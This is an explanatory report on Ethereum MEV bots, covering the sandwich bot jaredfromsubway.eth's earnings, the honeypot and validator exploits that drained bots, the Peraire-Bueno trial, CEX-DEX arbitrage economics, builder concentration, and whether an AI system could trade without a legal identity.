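The bot therefore kept about 15% of its revenue. EigenPhi counted 238,000 attacks, so each one brought in $171 on average and left about $26 after fees. EigenPhi found no separate payments to builders or validators, which means the bot paid builders entirely through gas fees and the $34.35 million already includes those payments.

Yannick, who runs similar bots under a pseudonym, told The Block that the real profit was $3.5 million to $4.5 million and that EigenPhi typically overestimates MEV revenue. The Block doesn't explain how he made this estimate, and he was a competitor. But he could easily be right if the fees are correct, because EigenPhi would only need to have overstated revenue by 5 to 7%. When a bot pays out most of its revenue, a small error in revenue causes a large error in profit. EigenPhi's software has since made much bigger errors in pricing obscure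 tokens.

Yannick also wrote that he had been paying validators 97% of his proceeds for months until jaredfromsubway.eth appeared and paid 99.9%. The bot can't have averaged 99.9%, because it would then have kept only about $40,000 of its $40.65 million, and Yannick's own profit estimate implies that it spent about 90% on fees. It probably bid 99.9% only where it had strong competition, and made most of its money on other trades.

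Protos' *Explained* gives another early figure, stating that the bot took at least 4,700 ETH, or $7.7 million, from its victims. This is far too low to be the bot's revenue, since it paid several times as much in fees alone. It would be a more reasonable estimate of profit, although Protos doesn't describe it that way.

### Several victims at once

According to Yannick, one of the bot's advantages was that it sandwiched several tokens in a single transaction and added arbitrage trades at the end of its bundles. EigenPhi's counts fit this description. By May 2023 the bot had sent 254,000 transactions, nearly all the first or last part of a sandwich. Those would make about 125,000 ordinary sandwiches, so the 238,000 attacks make sense if each pair of transactions contained almost two on average.

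Attacking several buyers of the same token together can also earn more than attacking each one separately. In the earlier pool A example, the bot made 138 USDC from one victim. If a second victim also spends 20,000 USDC before the bot sells, the profit rises to about 338 USDC, more than twice as much, because the bot still pays the pool's fee on only two trades. The second victim gets about 9.58 ETH instead of the 9.87 she expected before the bot and the first victim traded, so the attack works only if her slippage tolerance is at least 3%.

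In August 2024 the operator moved to a new contract, which EigenPhi calls Jared 2.0. EigenPhi linked it to the old one because the same account created both. The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth is back with a new MEV bot and new sandwich attacks* (2024) reports that the new contract soon processed over 85,000 transactions and generated about 765 ETH, or just under $2 million. It is unclear whether the 765 ETH is before or after fees.

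The new contract ran sandwiches of five or seven layers, with several victims in each. In a five-layer sandwich, the bot might make three transactions, with one victim's trade after the first and another's after the second. The middle transaction lets the bot adjust the price so that both victims get close to the worst deal they will accept. In some of these attacks, the bot began by depositing tokens in the pool instead of buying, and withdrew them afterwards, as just-in-time liquidity bots do.

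In October 2025, an EigenPhi post about the bot, listed in the company's newsletter *Wisdom of DeFi*, described a sandwich made of six transactions. By June 2026, the bot's two contracts had sent 6.4 million transactions, according to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*.

### Lifetime totals

The most reliable long-term figure is what the bot spent on gas, because every payment is recorded on the blockchain. ForkLog's *MEV Bot Emerges as Ethereum's Top Gas Consumer* cites Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum's records, for a total of 77,115 ETH since February 2023, worth $176.7 million at the prices when the bot paid (about $2,290 per ETH on average). Coinlive gives almost the same total, 76,916 ETH, for the period up to June 2024. The bot was then Ethereum's largest payer of gas fees, at over 210 ETH a day.

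ForkLog also repeats a claim from an account on X, formerly Twitter, that the bot generates "hundreds of ETH daily". The account is probably fake, because a representative of the bot said in Crypticwoods' *Interview with jaredfromsubway* that the team had no public social media accounts and that anyone on Twitter claiming to be Jared was an impostor.

An article from August 2026 put the bot's lifetime earnings at 117,000 ETH, which makes sense only as revenue before fees. At the bot's 15% margin in early 2023, a profit of 117,000 ETH would have required about 640,000 ETH in fees, more than eight times what it had paid by June 2024.

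The dollar value of 117,000 ETH depends heavily on the date. *Current price of Ethereum for August 14, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives a price of $1,875.30, down from $4,548.59 a year earlier. At the 2026 price, 117,000 ETH is worth about $219 million, and at the 2025 price about $532 million. To find what the revenue was worth when the bot earned it, one would instead have to convert each day's revenue at that day's price, as Etherscan does for the fees.

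If the 117,000 ETH figure is right, the bot's lifetime profit is probably in the thousands of ETH or the low tens of thousands. A 15% margin would leave about 18,000 ETH, worth $34 million at the mid-August 2026 price. EigenPhi's dashboard, once its three pricing errors are corrected, shows that sandwich bots as a group kept only about 3% in early 2026. At that margin, the bot would have made about 4,000 ETH, or $7.5 million. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that an attacker stole roughly that amount from the bot in June 2026, so the owners had probably earned more than the low estimate from sandwiches, unless they had put in money from elsewhere or made large gains on tokens.

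### Smaller profits

According to EigenPhi's data, jaredfromsubway.eth carried out about 70% of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum from November 2024 to October 2025. Over that year, the total extracted by all sandwich bots fell from nearly $10 million a month to about $2.5 million. After costs, the bots together kept an average of about $260,000 a month. One unusually profitable attack raised that average, so they kept less in a typical month.

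If the bot's share of the profit matched its share of the attacks, it made about $180,000 a month, or $2.2 million over the year. It had made more than that in one week of April 2023. The true share could be quite different. The bot may earn more per attack than its rivals because it has better software, or it may carry out so many attacks because it accepts a smaller profit on each.

Sandwich bots kept $8.7 million in the year to August 2025, according to Adadurov and colleagues' data, compared with about $3.1 million in the year to October 2025 in EigenPhi's data. Both totals are small relative to the bots' revenue, so modest differences in how the two sources price tokens or count costs could explain the gap.

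Sandwich bots' combined monthly earnings had fallen to about $50,000 by spring 2026, according to the corrected figures in *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*. Protos notes that sandwich bots have often pursued smaller and smaller gains as Ethereum transaction fees have fallen.

In an extreme example, the bot attacked a trade by Vitalik Buterin and gas used up its gain of about $5. The block number dates the trade to around 30 April 2026, although it attracted attention only in May. The Block reports that the bot committed more than $1.14 million in wrapped ETH, a token that represents ETH, to this attack. It could commit that much for so little gain because it got the money back within the same block.

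### What outsiders can't see

None of these estimates subtract salaries or server costs. The representative who spoke to Crypticwoods described the team as small and joked that it had between one and 10,000 members. Split equally, the $2.2 million from the year to October 2025 would come to over $700,000 each for three people or $110,000 each for 20, before other costs.

EigenPhi's profit figure of $6.3 million also leaves out gains and losses on tokens that the bot kept, because it covers only sandwich trades. The representative claimed that the team put much of its effort into speculation and used machine learning and sentiment analysis to pick tokens, including PEPE. A few of these bets could have earned more than all the sandwich trades or wiped out their profit. The team also kept most of its profits in ETH, whose price fell by 59% in the year to August 2026.

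Crypticwoods isn't entirely independent, since it discloses that it later received a grant from the bot. The record does support one complaint the representative made, that supposed experts published ridiculous figures for MEV profits.

The bot would be more profitable than it appears if builders privately returned part of the fees it paid on the blockchain, through an unrelated address or a bank account. In 2023 EigenPhi saw no sign that the bot favoured particular builders, but this doesn't rule out such rebates.

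The owners may also have other wallets. Analysts could connect the second contract to the first because the same account created both. If the owners ran another bot from a new account with no visible connection to the old one, none of the totals above would include its profits and losses.

Even a complete list of wallets wouldn't show what the bot earned, because not all money that arrives in a wallet is income. The representative recalled a day when the bot's balance rose by about $1.5 million for no obvious reason. A competitor had sent it by mistake, and the team says it returned the money after a few hours of hesitation.

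## How do attackers take money from bots?

Anyone who can work out what makes an MEV bot trade can set a trap for it. Some attackers have baited bots with fake tokens, and others have exploited mistakes in the bots' code. In April 2023, two brothers used their own validator to take about $25 million from sandwich bots. In June 2026, jaredfromsubway.eth lost about $7.5 million.

### A fake market for one bot

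The June 2026 theft relied on token approvals. An approval lets a contract take up to a set amount of a token from an account. It lasts until the contract has taken the full amount or the account cancels it. If a bot approves a contract for 10 USDC and the contract takes only 4, the contract can still take the other 6 a week later.

*The Predator Becomes the Prey*, an incident report by the security company Blockaid, describes how the attacker collected such approvals. The attacker created imitations of USDC, USDT and wrapped ETH (WETH) and liquidity pools to trade them in, and set the prices so that the bot's software would detect an arbitrage. In one early trade, the bot spent 0.602 WETH and got back 0.603, a real gain of about $2 that the attacker paid for.

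Each of these trades required the bot to approve one of the attacker's contracts. At first the contracts took the full amount approved, as a legitimate contract would. Later they left the approvals unused but still paid the bot a small profit. The bot didn't check for leftover approvals or cancel them. The approvals grew from about 0.007 WETH to about 92 WETH (roughly $160,000) each. In total the bot granted 423 approvals in 42 transactions.

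On the evening of 20 June, the attacker used all the open approvals in a single transaction to move 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT out of the bot's contract. The bot had granted all of these approvals itself, without anyone stealing a key or breaking into Ethereum.

Accounts of the preparation differ. The Block, citing Blockaid, reports that the attacker deployed 66 fake tokens over several weeks. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* counts 131 fake tokens and says the attacker used 66 of them in the theft, 60 of which had approvals from this bot. According to CertiK's block numbers, the bot first traded about 21 hours before the theft, and the attacker began leaving approvals unused within the last hour. The planning may well have taken weeks, since the attacker's wallet received its first 20 ETH or so on 7 June, but getting the bot's approvals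 took less than a day.

These trades would have passed an obvious safety check, which cancels any transaction that leaves the bot with less money than before, because they left it with slightly more. The check does protect bots from many other bad trades.

*~$18M Lost* (2026), a report by another security company, BlockSec, recommends that bots check after each trade whether the other contract has used up its approval, and cancel whatever remains. Blockaid recommends screening every transaction before the bot signs it, and sells a product that does so. Blockaid claims its product would have blocked the approvals because it had already flagged the attacker's contracts as malicious. But it reports only that it flagged them before the final theft, without giving a time, so it's unclear whether the flags came early enough to stop the approvals.

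A bot could also refuse to trade tokens its owner hasn't vetted. That would have stopped this attack, but jaredfromsubway.eth would have lost much of its business, which depended on trading thousands of obscure tokens.

### After the theft

The companies that issue USDC and USDT can freeze those tokens, but nobody can freeze ETH. The attacker swapped everything for about 4,427 ETH. According to CertiK, the attacker then sent 3,000 ETH to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's deposits to hide who withdraws what. The attacker exchanged another 1,422 ETH for about $2.44 million in DAI, a dollar token that no company can freeze, and still held the DAI when CertiK published its report.

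Protos reports that the bot's real operator then sent the attacker a message on the blockchain, beginning "Well played". The operator asked for 2,150 ETH back, about half the stolen money, within 48 hours and threatened legal action otherwise. Other people who claimed to be victims of the bot also wrote to the attacker and asked for a share. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any funds, and The Block's article, updated in October 2026, still describes the attacker's identity as unclear.

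Many news reports put the loss at $15 million, a figure that came from an X account that used the bot's name and offered a $1 million reward. *Sandwich-Bot Slayer* (Oramas, 2026) attributes the claim to the operator but notes that nobody had confirmed it. The Block found that the account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promoting tokens, and concluded that it was probably an impostor. BlockSec also lists a $15 million loss, but it took that figure from the same claim. It traced only about $7.5 million on the blockchain, and no security firm has traced more.

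### Earlier traps

Bait tokens date back to at least March 2021, when a developer published a token contract called Salmonella. The contract worked normally for its owner but gave anyone else only 10% of the tokens they bought, while the blockchain's log showed the full amount. The owner placed a large order for the token in the public mempool. A sandwich bot bought ahead of the order and received a tenth of the tokens it paid for, and its ETH stayed in a pool from which the owner could take it. Bots reportedly lost about 100 ETH this way.

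Salmonella worked because the bots relied on the log. A bot that compares its actual balances before and after a purchase can detect the missing tokens. The 2026 attacker needed a slower trap, with real profits for the bots, to get past such checks.

Other attackers exploit a flaw in the bot's own contract instead of baiting it. In September 2022, a bot known as 0xbadc0de, after the first characters of its address, made about 800 ETH when a trader accidentally sold tokens worth about $1.8 million for around $500. About an hour later, an attacker took 1,101 ETH from the bot. The contract's function for receiving flash loans from dYdX didn't check who was calling it, so the attacker called it directly and made the contract approve the withdrawal of its WETH.

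The owner's bot won one of the most valuable arbitrages of the year, then lost all of that money and 300 ETH more because its contract lacked one check. The contract's code had been public all along, so anyone could have studied it for weaknesses, and a very profitable trade gives people a reason to do so.

### The validator that broke the bundles

A sandwich bot relies on the builder and the proposer to keep its bundle intact. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exploited this reliance in April 2023.

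According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, the brothers sent eight bait orders to the public mempool, timed for a slot in which their own validator was the proposer. Sandwich bots built bundles around the orders, and a builder put those bundles into a block. The validator had to sign the block's header before it could see the contents. It signed a deliberately invalid header, and the relay, Ultrasound, failed to detect this and released the contents.

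Because the signed block was invalid, the rest of the network rejected it, and the brothers could publish their own block. They left the bots' purchases in place but replaced the bait orders with large sales of the same tokens. The bots bought at rising prices, the brothers sold to them, and the bots ended up with almost worthless tokens.

UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* puts the brothers' penalty for signing two blocks in one slot at about 1 ETH, then worth about $2,000. The bots lost about $25 million. A penalty that small can't deter anyone who has found a way to take millions from a single block.

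### The trial of the Peraire-Bueno brothers

In May 2024 US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. It was the country's first criminal case about MEV. The alleged victims were three cryptocurrency traders, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. Prosecutors argued that the brothers had lied to get other people's money and that lying on Ethereum was no different from lying over the phone. The defence called the brothers' actions a risky but legitimate trade against bots that were themselves trying to exploit other traders.

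Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jury deliberated for three days and couldn't agree. One juror later told prosecutors that the difficulty had been working out which legal standard applied. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported that prosecutors asked within days for a new trial, to start as early as February 2026.

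Instead, Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it. Clarke found none:

- The bait orders promised the bots nothing. A trader who puts an order in the public mempool hasn't agreed to let a bot sandwich it.
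- The invalid signature didn't influence the relay's behaviour, because the relay never checked the false parts.
- Prosecutors hadn't shown that a validator's signature is a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally be a commitment to propose the block or pay the penalty.

Clarke also distinguished the bait orders from spoofing, in which a trader on a regulated market places orders he intends to cancel. Spoofing breaks that market's rules and creates a false impression of supply or demand. Ethereum had no comparable terms of use binding the brothers. She relied on a 2025 decision in which another judge overturned the fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had withdrawn over $100 million from the trading platform Mango Markets after manipulating its prices.

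The acquittal doesn't make it legal to rob bots. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that Clarke ruled only on the charges before her and left open whether the brothers had committed other crimes. Steptoe adds that clearer rules or binding terms of use might have brought the case closer to spoofing. If prosecutors can find the person who robbed jaredfromsubway.eth, that person might be easier to convict than the brothers, since naming a fake token "Wrapped Ether" looks more like a false statement than placing an order does.

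### How long would it take to earn the money back?

jaredfromsubway.eth's share of attacks suggests it was making around $2.2 million a year before the theft, so the $7.5 million it lost would be more than three years' profit. In early 2026, all of Ethereum's sandwich bots together kept about $50,000 a month. At that rate, they would need over 12 years to earn $7.5 million.

Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, reports a total of 60,000 to 90,000 sandwich attacks a month for the year to October 2025. The bots earned about $260,000 a month after costs in that period, or roughly $3 to $4 per attack. At that margin, bots would need about two million successful attacks to earn the $7.5 million that the attacker took in one transaction.

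Sandwich bots lost $25 million in April 2023. That was about four times what jaredfromsubway.eth made in its first ten weeks, by EigenPhi's count, even though those weeks included that spring's memecoin boom.

These comparisons involve some of the largest known losses, so they don't show what an average bot loses to attackers in a year. Small thefts rarely make the news, and many bots may never suffer a theft. But a searcher who estimates profits from a few good months will probably leave out the rare loss that could erase those profits.

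A thief can take at most what the bot holds or has approved, so the obvious precaution is to keep little money in it. An arbitrage bot can do this by borrowing through flash loans and regularly moving its profits elsewhere. A sandwich bot can't use flash loans this way because it buys and sells in separate transactions, with the victim's order in between. It has to hold enough of its own money for the largest order it wants to attack.

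## Which strategies need exchange accounts and private deals?

CEX-DEX arbitrage needs an account at a centralized exchange, because one side of every trade happens there. Private deals between searchers and builders also matter most in this strategy. Three searchers with close ties to builders took about 73% of the money that Wu and colleagues traced between August 2023 and March 2025. Atomic arbitrage, sandwiches and liquidations need no exchange account, but a searcher still depends on builders to include its trades. On BNB Chain, the two largest builders now run their own arbitrage bots.

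### One trade in two places

Suppose a liquidity pool holds 10,000 ETH and 20 million USDC, so ETH costs 2,000 USDC there. On Binance the price has just risen to 2,020. A CEX-DEX bot does the following:

1. It compares the two prices and calculates the best trade. With a pool fee of 0.3%, it should buy 33.8 ETH for about 68,050 USDC. Any further ETH would cost more than Binance pays for it.
2. It sends the purchase to builders. It expects to gain about 231 USDC and offers the builder 141 of that to run its trade before anyone else's in that pool.
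3. A builder includes the purchase, and the proposer publishes the block.
4. The bot sees the block and sells 33.8 ETH on Binance, usually within a second or two. After the exchange's fee, it receives about 68,280 USDC.

The bot is left with about 90 USDC before gas. Traders call the sale in step 4 the hedge, because it removes the risk that ETH falls while the bot holds it.

The bot buys on-chain first because that is the trade that may fail. A rival may outbid it, or another builder may win the slot. If the bot had already sold its ETH on Binance, it would have to buy it back at whatever price it could get.

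This sequence still leaves a short period of risk. If ETH drops to 2,014 USDC before the bot sells, the trade gains only 28 USDC. The bot has already paid the builder 141 USDC, so it loses 113 USDC. Ethereum can't undo the purchase the way it would undo a failed atomic arbitrage.

The trade also leaves the bot with 33.8 more ETH on Ethereum and 33.8 less on Binance, while its USDC balances shift the other way. If the price keeps rising, the bot will run out of ETH to sell on Binance and USDC to spend on-chain. It must then transfer tokens between Binance and Ethereum, and it can't trade with them until they arrive.

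### What the searcher needs

- A verified exchange account. Large exchanges such as Binance require customers to prove their identity.
- Low trading fees. Wu and colleagues assume that searchers pay Binance's lowest rate, 0.01725%, or about 17 cents per $1,000. On average, the searchers in their data made 37 cents per $1,000 after paying builders. If they had paid the exchange 0.1%, or $1 per $1,000, they would have lost money on the same trades.
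- Its own money on both sides. A flash loan can't cover the time between the purchase and the hedge.
- Fast connections to the exchange, the Ethereum network and the builders. The later a bot can set its bid, the fresher the price it uses. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on the Flashbots forum, describes how the leading builders moved closer to the relays so that they could react faster to new information.
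- Limits on risk. A bot needs rules for how much of each token it may hold and when to sell at a loss. Selling a little-known token quickly pushes its price down, but selling it slowly gives the price time to fall by itself.

### Estimating the half that nobody can see

Wu and colleagues first identified on-chain trades that were probably half of an arbitrage. Each trade never appeared in the public mempool, was the first in its direction in at least one pool in its block, and swapped two tokens listed on Binance. After they excluded other known kinds of MEV and ordinary users' trades, 8.7 million transactions remained.

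They then had to work out when each searcher hedged. If a bot buys an amount x of token A with an amount y of token B, and hedges at time t, its revenue is

revenue(t) = x·P_A(t) − y·P_B(t) − exchange fees,

where P_A and P_B are the tokens' dollar prices on Binance. Wu and colleagues calculated this for every half second from one second before the block's official time to ten seconds after it, and divided it by the size of the trade.

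For most searchers, the typical return held steady or rose at first and then fell. Wu and colleagues take the peak as the time when the searcher hedged, because its own selling on Binance should then start to push the price against it. The peak came after 0.5 seconds for SCP, 1 second for Kayle and 1.5 seconds for Wintermute, and within 2 seconds for every searcher. This evidence is indirect, since rivals reacting to the same price gap would also move the price on Binance.

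Four searchers showed no clear peak, probably because they held their tokens for longer, so Wu and colleagues left them out of the profit estimates. They also dropped trades whose revenue never covered the base fee. These trades were probably adjustments to a searcher's holdings.

### What the searchers earned

The remaining 19 searchers made 7.2 million trades worth $241.7 billion and extracted $233.8 million, or about $32 per trade. In total, they paid builders about $144 million and made about $90 million in net profit. The table shows eight of them. Wintermute and SCP are trading firms, and the other names are nicknames for groups of blockchain addresses.

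| Searcher | Extracted value | Builder payments | Net profit | Median profit per trade | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | $1.65 | 20.9% |
| SCP | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | $0.86 | 18.5% |
| Kayle | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | $1.15 | 27.9% |
| Shen | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | $3.77 | 53.2% |
| Lucian | $10.9m | $3.9m | $7.0m | $5.83 | 45.8% |
| Galio | $9.9m | $4.5m | $5.4m | $7.10 | 31.7% |
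| Maokai | $4.4m | $1.1m | $3.3m | $35.13 | 69.7% |
| Graves | $0.17m | $0.35m | −$0.18m | −$19.34 | −272.1% |

Wu and colleagues describe these estimates as upper bounds for the trades covered. The method ignores how far a searcher's own hedge moves the price and assumes that each searcher sells when its typical return is highest. The error is probably largest for searchers such as Maokai, who mostly trade lesser-known tokens.

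But the data also leave out tokens that Binance doesn't list and money that builders privately returned to searchers, so the true total for the whole market could be higher than $233.8 million.

Another estimate suggests much smaller margins. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, cite earlier research by the investment firm Greenfield, which also used Binance prices. Greenfield assumed that searchers keep about 10% of what they extract on average, and up to 30% on the largest opportunities. At 10%, the 19 searchers would have kept $23 million instead of $90 million.

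The money went to fewer and fewer searchers. Wintermute, SCP and Kayle took $170.8 million over the whole period, about 73% of the total, and their share reached around 90% in the first quarter of 2025. By then, only 11 of the 23 searchers that Wu and colleagues tracked were still active.

The leading searchers mostly trade ETH, Bitcoin and dollar tokens. They often trade more than $10,000 at a time and earn less than 0.1% on a typical trade before paying the builder. Smaller searchers look for larger price gaps in lesser-known tokens, where they typically earn 0.2% to 1.2%. Their median trade is usually below $5,000, because larger trades would move the price too far.

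### Mergers and exclusive deals

For most of this period, the two largest searchers each shared an owner with a builder: Wintermute with rsync, and SCP with Beaverbuild. Such a builder gets profitable trades that its rivals lack, so it can outbid them for the slot. The searcher gets its trades into more blocks and can decide on them later, using fresher prices.

Wintermute and SCP passed nearly 90% of their extracted value to their own builders when those builders won the slot, so the searcher's low margin understates what the combined business earned. SCP made $11.1 million on its trades in blocks built by Beaverbuild, its own builder, which kept $66.7 million. Many other searchers and users also paid Beaverbuild.

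A searcher can also make an exclusive deal with a builder it doesn't own. Kayle appears to have had one with Titan. From June to September 2024, Titan won a larger share of blocks on days when Kayle's trades in its blocks made up a larger share of all CEX-DEX trading (correlation 0.74). Each share also predicted the other a day later, which suggests that the two helped each other grow. More directly, a study of both winning and losing blocks at one relay over 38 slots found Kayle's trades only in Titan's blocks.

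Graves sent all its trades to Titan and paid twice what it is estimated to have extracted. Titan may have privately returned some of the money, or the estimate may be wrong.

Wu and colleagues call searchers neutral if they don't send most of their trading volume to one builder. Neutral searchers typically kept 30–70% of the value of a trade, compared with 20–40% for most searchers with a preferred builder. The main explanation is that a neutral searcher gains nothing from helping a builder win more blocks, so it pays only what it must to get into the block.

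Part of the difference may come from which tokens they trade. Many neutral searchers specialize in lesser-known tokens, where there are fewer rivals and the method overstates profits most. But this can't explain every case. Riven, a neutral searcher that traded almost only major tokens, had a median margin of 42.5%. Ahri, another neutral searcher, traded only major tokens and kept 22.8%.

The neutral searchers had high margins, but several stopped trading as the leaders grew, so a newcomer can't assume it would earn the margins in the table.

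### Why a searcher has to trust the builder

A searcher may never find out that a builder has copied its trade. In the model that Adadurov and colleagues use, the builder leaves the searcher's original transaction out of the block and the searcher pays nothing, just as if a rival had outbid it.

A searcher who sends a liquidation to a builder risks having the builder copy it. Adadurov and colleagues estimate, from a small number of liquidations, that a builder could capture 88% of a liquidation's value this way. On average, copying would have earned builders about $2,600 more per liquidation than accepting the searcher's bid.

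A builder with its own searcher could also tell that searcher about rivals' bids, which would be a particular problem in CEX-DEX arbitrage. A neutral searcher that sent a trade to Beaverbuild in 2024 was showing it to the owner of SCP, which had its own exchange account and could have hedged the same trade. A searcher that avoided Beaverbuild would have missed every block it won.

An exclusive deal limits this risk to one builder. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) gives secrecy as one reason for such deals. A builder may also offer exact placement in the block, or refund part of a payment when a searcher has bid far more than necessary.

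BuilderNet tries to make this trust unnecessary. It is a network of builders that share transactions and run their software on sealed hardware, which is meant to stop even the operator from reading the bundles. But the hardware makes BuilderNet slower, and the rules bar members from adding their own improvements to the software.

### The builder market in 2026

Beaverbuild, which built about 40% of Ethereum's blocks at the time, announced in 2025 that it would close its own builder and join BuilderNet. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that many of its partners went to Titan instead. SCP now sends its trades only to BuilderNet, and its share of the priority fees and builder payments from CEX-DEX arbitrage has fallen to roughly 5%.

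Wintermute took the opposite route. It closed rsync in December 2025, after it had begun sending its trades to Titan, probably under an exclusive deal. Wintermute's share of those payments then rose to about 70%, but it has since faced serious competition from newcomers. In May 2026, one of the two biggest payers of priority fees on Ethereum was a CEX-DEX searcher known only by an address beginning with 0xbdb3, which also seems to trade exclusively through Titan.

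By August 2026, Titan was building about half of Ethereum's blocks but receiving 80–85% of what builders kept after paying proposers. Rated's *PBS Landscape*, which covers about a day's worth of blocks from mid-2026, shows that Titan built 50.6% of them, BuilderNet 29.9% and Quasar, a newer builder, 15.5%. Rosenmayr and Samadi think four of the seven addresses that paid the most in priority fees deal only with Titan. The largest, jaredfromsubway.eth, sends its bundles to all the major builders.

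These figures overstate Titan's profit, because builders later refund part of the money to their partners, and outsiders can't trace most of those refunds. Some of the money also came from one accident in March 2026, when a user of Aave's website accepted a terrible price on a large swap and lost $50 million. A bot then paid about $34 million to trade directly after the swap, in a block that Titan built. Greenfield, which published this research, has invested in Titan's parent company.

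### BNB Chain's builders became arbitrageurs

Anyone can start a builder on Ethereum, but BNB Chain admits only builders on an approved list. *MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two approved builders, 48Club and Blockrazor, produced over 87% of the chain's builder-made blocks between April 2025 and February 2026. Builders there send their bids to about 40 validators without a relay.

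Until late May 2025, independent searchers made most of the arbitrage trades that Wang and colleagues observed, and builders took a share. The two leading builders then began using their own arbitrage contracts on a large scale. Wang and colleagues attribute 9.63 million arbitrages to these contracts. The trades were atomic and mostly went through two or three pools, so neither builder needed an exchange account for them.

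The builders kept about $2.2 million from these trades after gas and payouts, or roughly 23 cents per trade. 48Club made three quarters of the total. Wang and colleagues also state that the two builders captured over 90% of all MEV profits on the chain, but their profit data cover only these two builders and so can't show what everyone else earned.

Independent searchers may not have disappeared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside searcher can find a trade and sell it privately to a builder, whose contract then carries it out. On the blockchain, this looks the same as a trade the builder found itself.

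Such a searcher often has less than 200 milliseconds to deliver a bundle, which leaves very little time to negotiate. The paper gives the time between blocks as three seconds, but its block numbers imply about 0.75 seconds, and a shorter interval would favour the builders even more.

### Arbitrage between blockchains

If ETH is cheaper on Arbitrum than on Base, a bot can buy it on Arbitrum and sell it on Base without an exchange account. The bot must either hold funds on both chains and trade on each at nearly the same time, or buy the ETH on Arbitrum and send it to Base through a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

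*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 242,535 arbitrages between chains, covering nine blockchains. Trades that used money already held on both chains took nine seconds on average, while those that used a bridge took 242. The trades were worth $868.64 million in total, which is probably trading volume, since net profit from arbitrage between chains was only $8.65 million in the year to August 2024.

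The price can change while the tokens are on the bridge. Ye and colleagues calculate how much a cautious trader should risk:

best trade size = p(μ − p) / (λσ²).

Here p is the price on the first chain, μ is the price the trader expects on the second chain when the tokens arrive, σ² measures the uncertainty about that price, and λ is the trader's dislike of risk. If prices move randomly, σ² grows in proportion to the waiting time. For the same price gap, a trader who waits 242 seconds should therefore trade about 1/27 as much as one who waits nine.

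The bridge transfer is also public, so another bot can detect it, predict what the tokens' owner will do on the second chain, and trade there before the tokens arrive.

Ye and colleagues simulate AI agents in this market and find that a $10,000 trade between two rollups would be profitable in 63% of the periods they examined. This seems too optimistic because their cost formula includes gas and bridge fees but not the pools' trading fees. Even the cheapest pools in the sample charge 0.01% per trade, so buying and selling would cost at least 0.02%, which is more than the average price gap of 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base in their data.

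### Trading without a legal identity

An AI system can't open a verified exchange account in its own name, because it isn't a legal person. It could hold tokens on a blockchain and send bundles to Ethereum's builders without an account. Adadurov and colleagues count 558 searchers in Titan's blocks and 529 in Beaverbuild's, so ordinary bundles don't require a special relationship with a builder.

For CEX-DEX arbitrage, a person or company would have to open an exchange account and give the program an API key, a code that lets software place orders. The program could then hedge its trades by itself. But the account holder would legally control the money and could withdraw it or cancel the key at any time. The exchange could also freeze the account if its rules forbid trading on someone else's behalf.

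The intermediary would also want to be paid. A trading firm with low fees could offer the best terms, but an average profit of 37 cents per $1,000 leaves little to share, and the firm might prefer to run the strategy itself.

Private deals with builders may be easier to get. Rosenmayr and Samadi believe that jaredfromsubway.eth, whose owners have never publicly identified themselves, once had an exclusive deal with Beaverbuild. The builder may have known privately who they were. Such deals often depend on refunds that the builder pays later, and a searcher without a legal identity couldn't sue if the builder didn't pay. It could only take its trades to another builder, which matters to the first builder if the searcher is large.

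Owning a builder would avoid that problem on Ethereum, but it would be expensive. New builders often bid more than their blocks are worth to win market share, and around September 2025 builders lost money on 70–82% of all blocks. On BNB Chain, a new builder would also have to get onto the approved list.

Arbitrage between blockchains doesn't require an exchange account or a private deal, so a program with enough money could do it directly. But all the searchers in that market together made a little over half as much per year as Wintermute alone made from CEX-DEX arbitrage, by Wu and colleagues' estimate.

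## How much human work does a bot need?

An MEV bot trades without anyone approving each trade, but people still maintain it and come up with its strategies. Calling a bot "autonomous" doesn't distinguish between these jobs. Maintainers keep a strategy working by following new exchanges, network upgrades and rivals, while inventing a strategy requires finding a source of profit that few others know about. By 2026, coding agents (AI programs that write and test software) could do part of the maintenance, but little published evidence shows that they can do it profitably.

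### What searchers do

*Light into Darkness* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,052 bots on Ethereum and divided a bot's life into birth, running and death. The owner writes a contract and puts it on the blockchain, uses it while it makes money, and then abandons it. Nobody can edit the contract's code once it is on the blockchain, so most changes require a new contract.

In 75.3% of the bots, the contract only carried out instructions from a program on the owner's computers. The other contracts did some of the calculations themselves. Together the bots earned about $40 million, an average of just under $20,000 each, which would pay a programmer for only a few months.

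Much of the work is adding new exchanges and lenders to the bot, as a searcher known as MEV Senpai told the crypto researcher Hasu in *Interview with a Searcher* in 2021. When Uniswap v3 introduced a more complicated type of pool, only one or two bots traded there for a while, because its prices were harder to calculate. Liquity, a new lending protocol, had some huge liquidations in May 2021, but hardly any searchers had prepared a bot for them.

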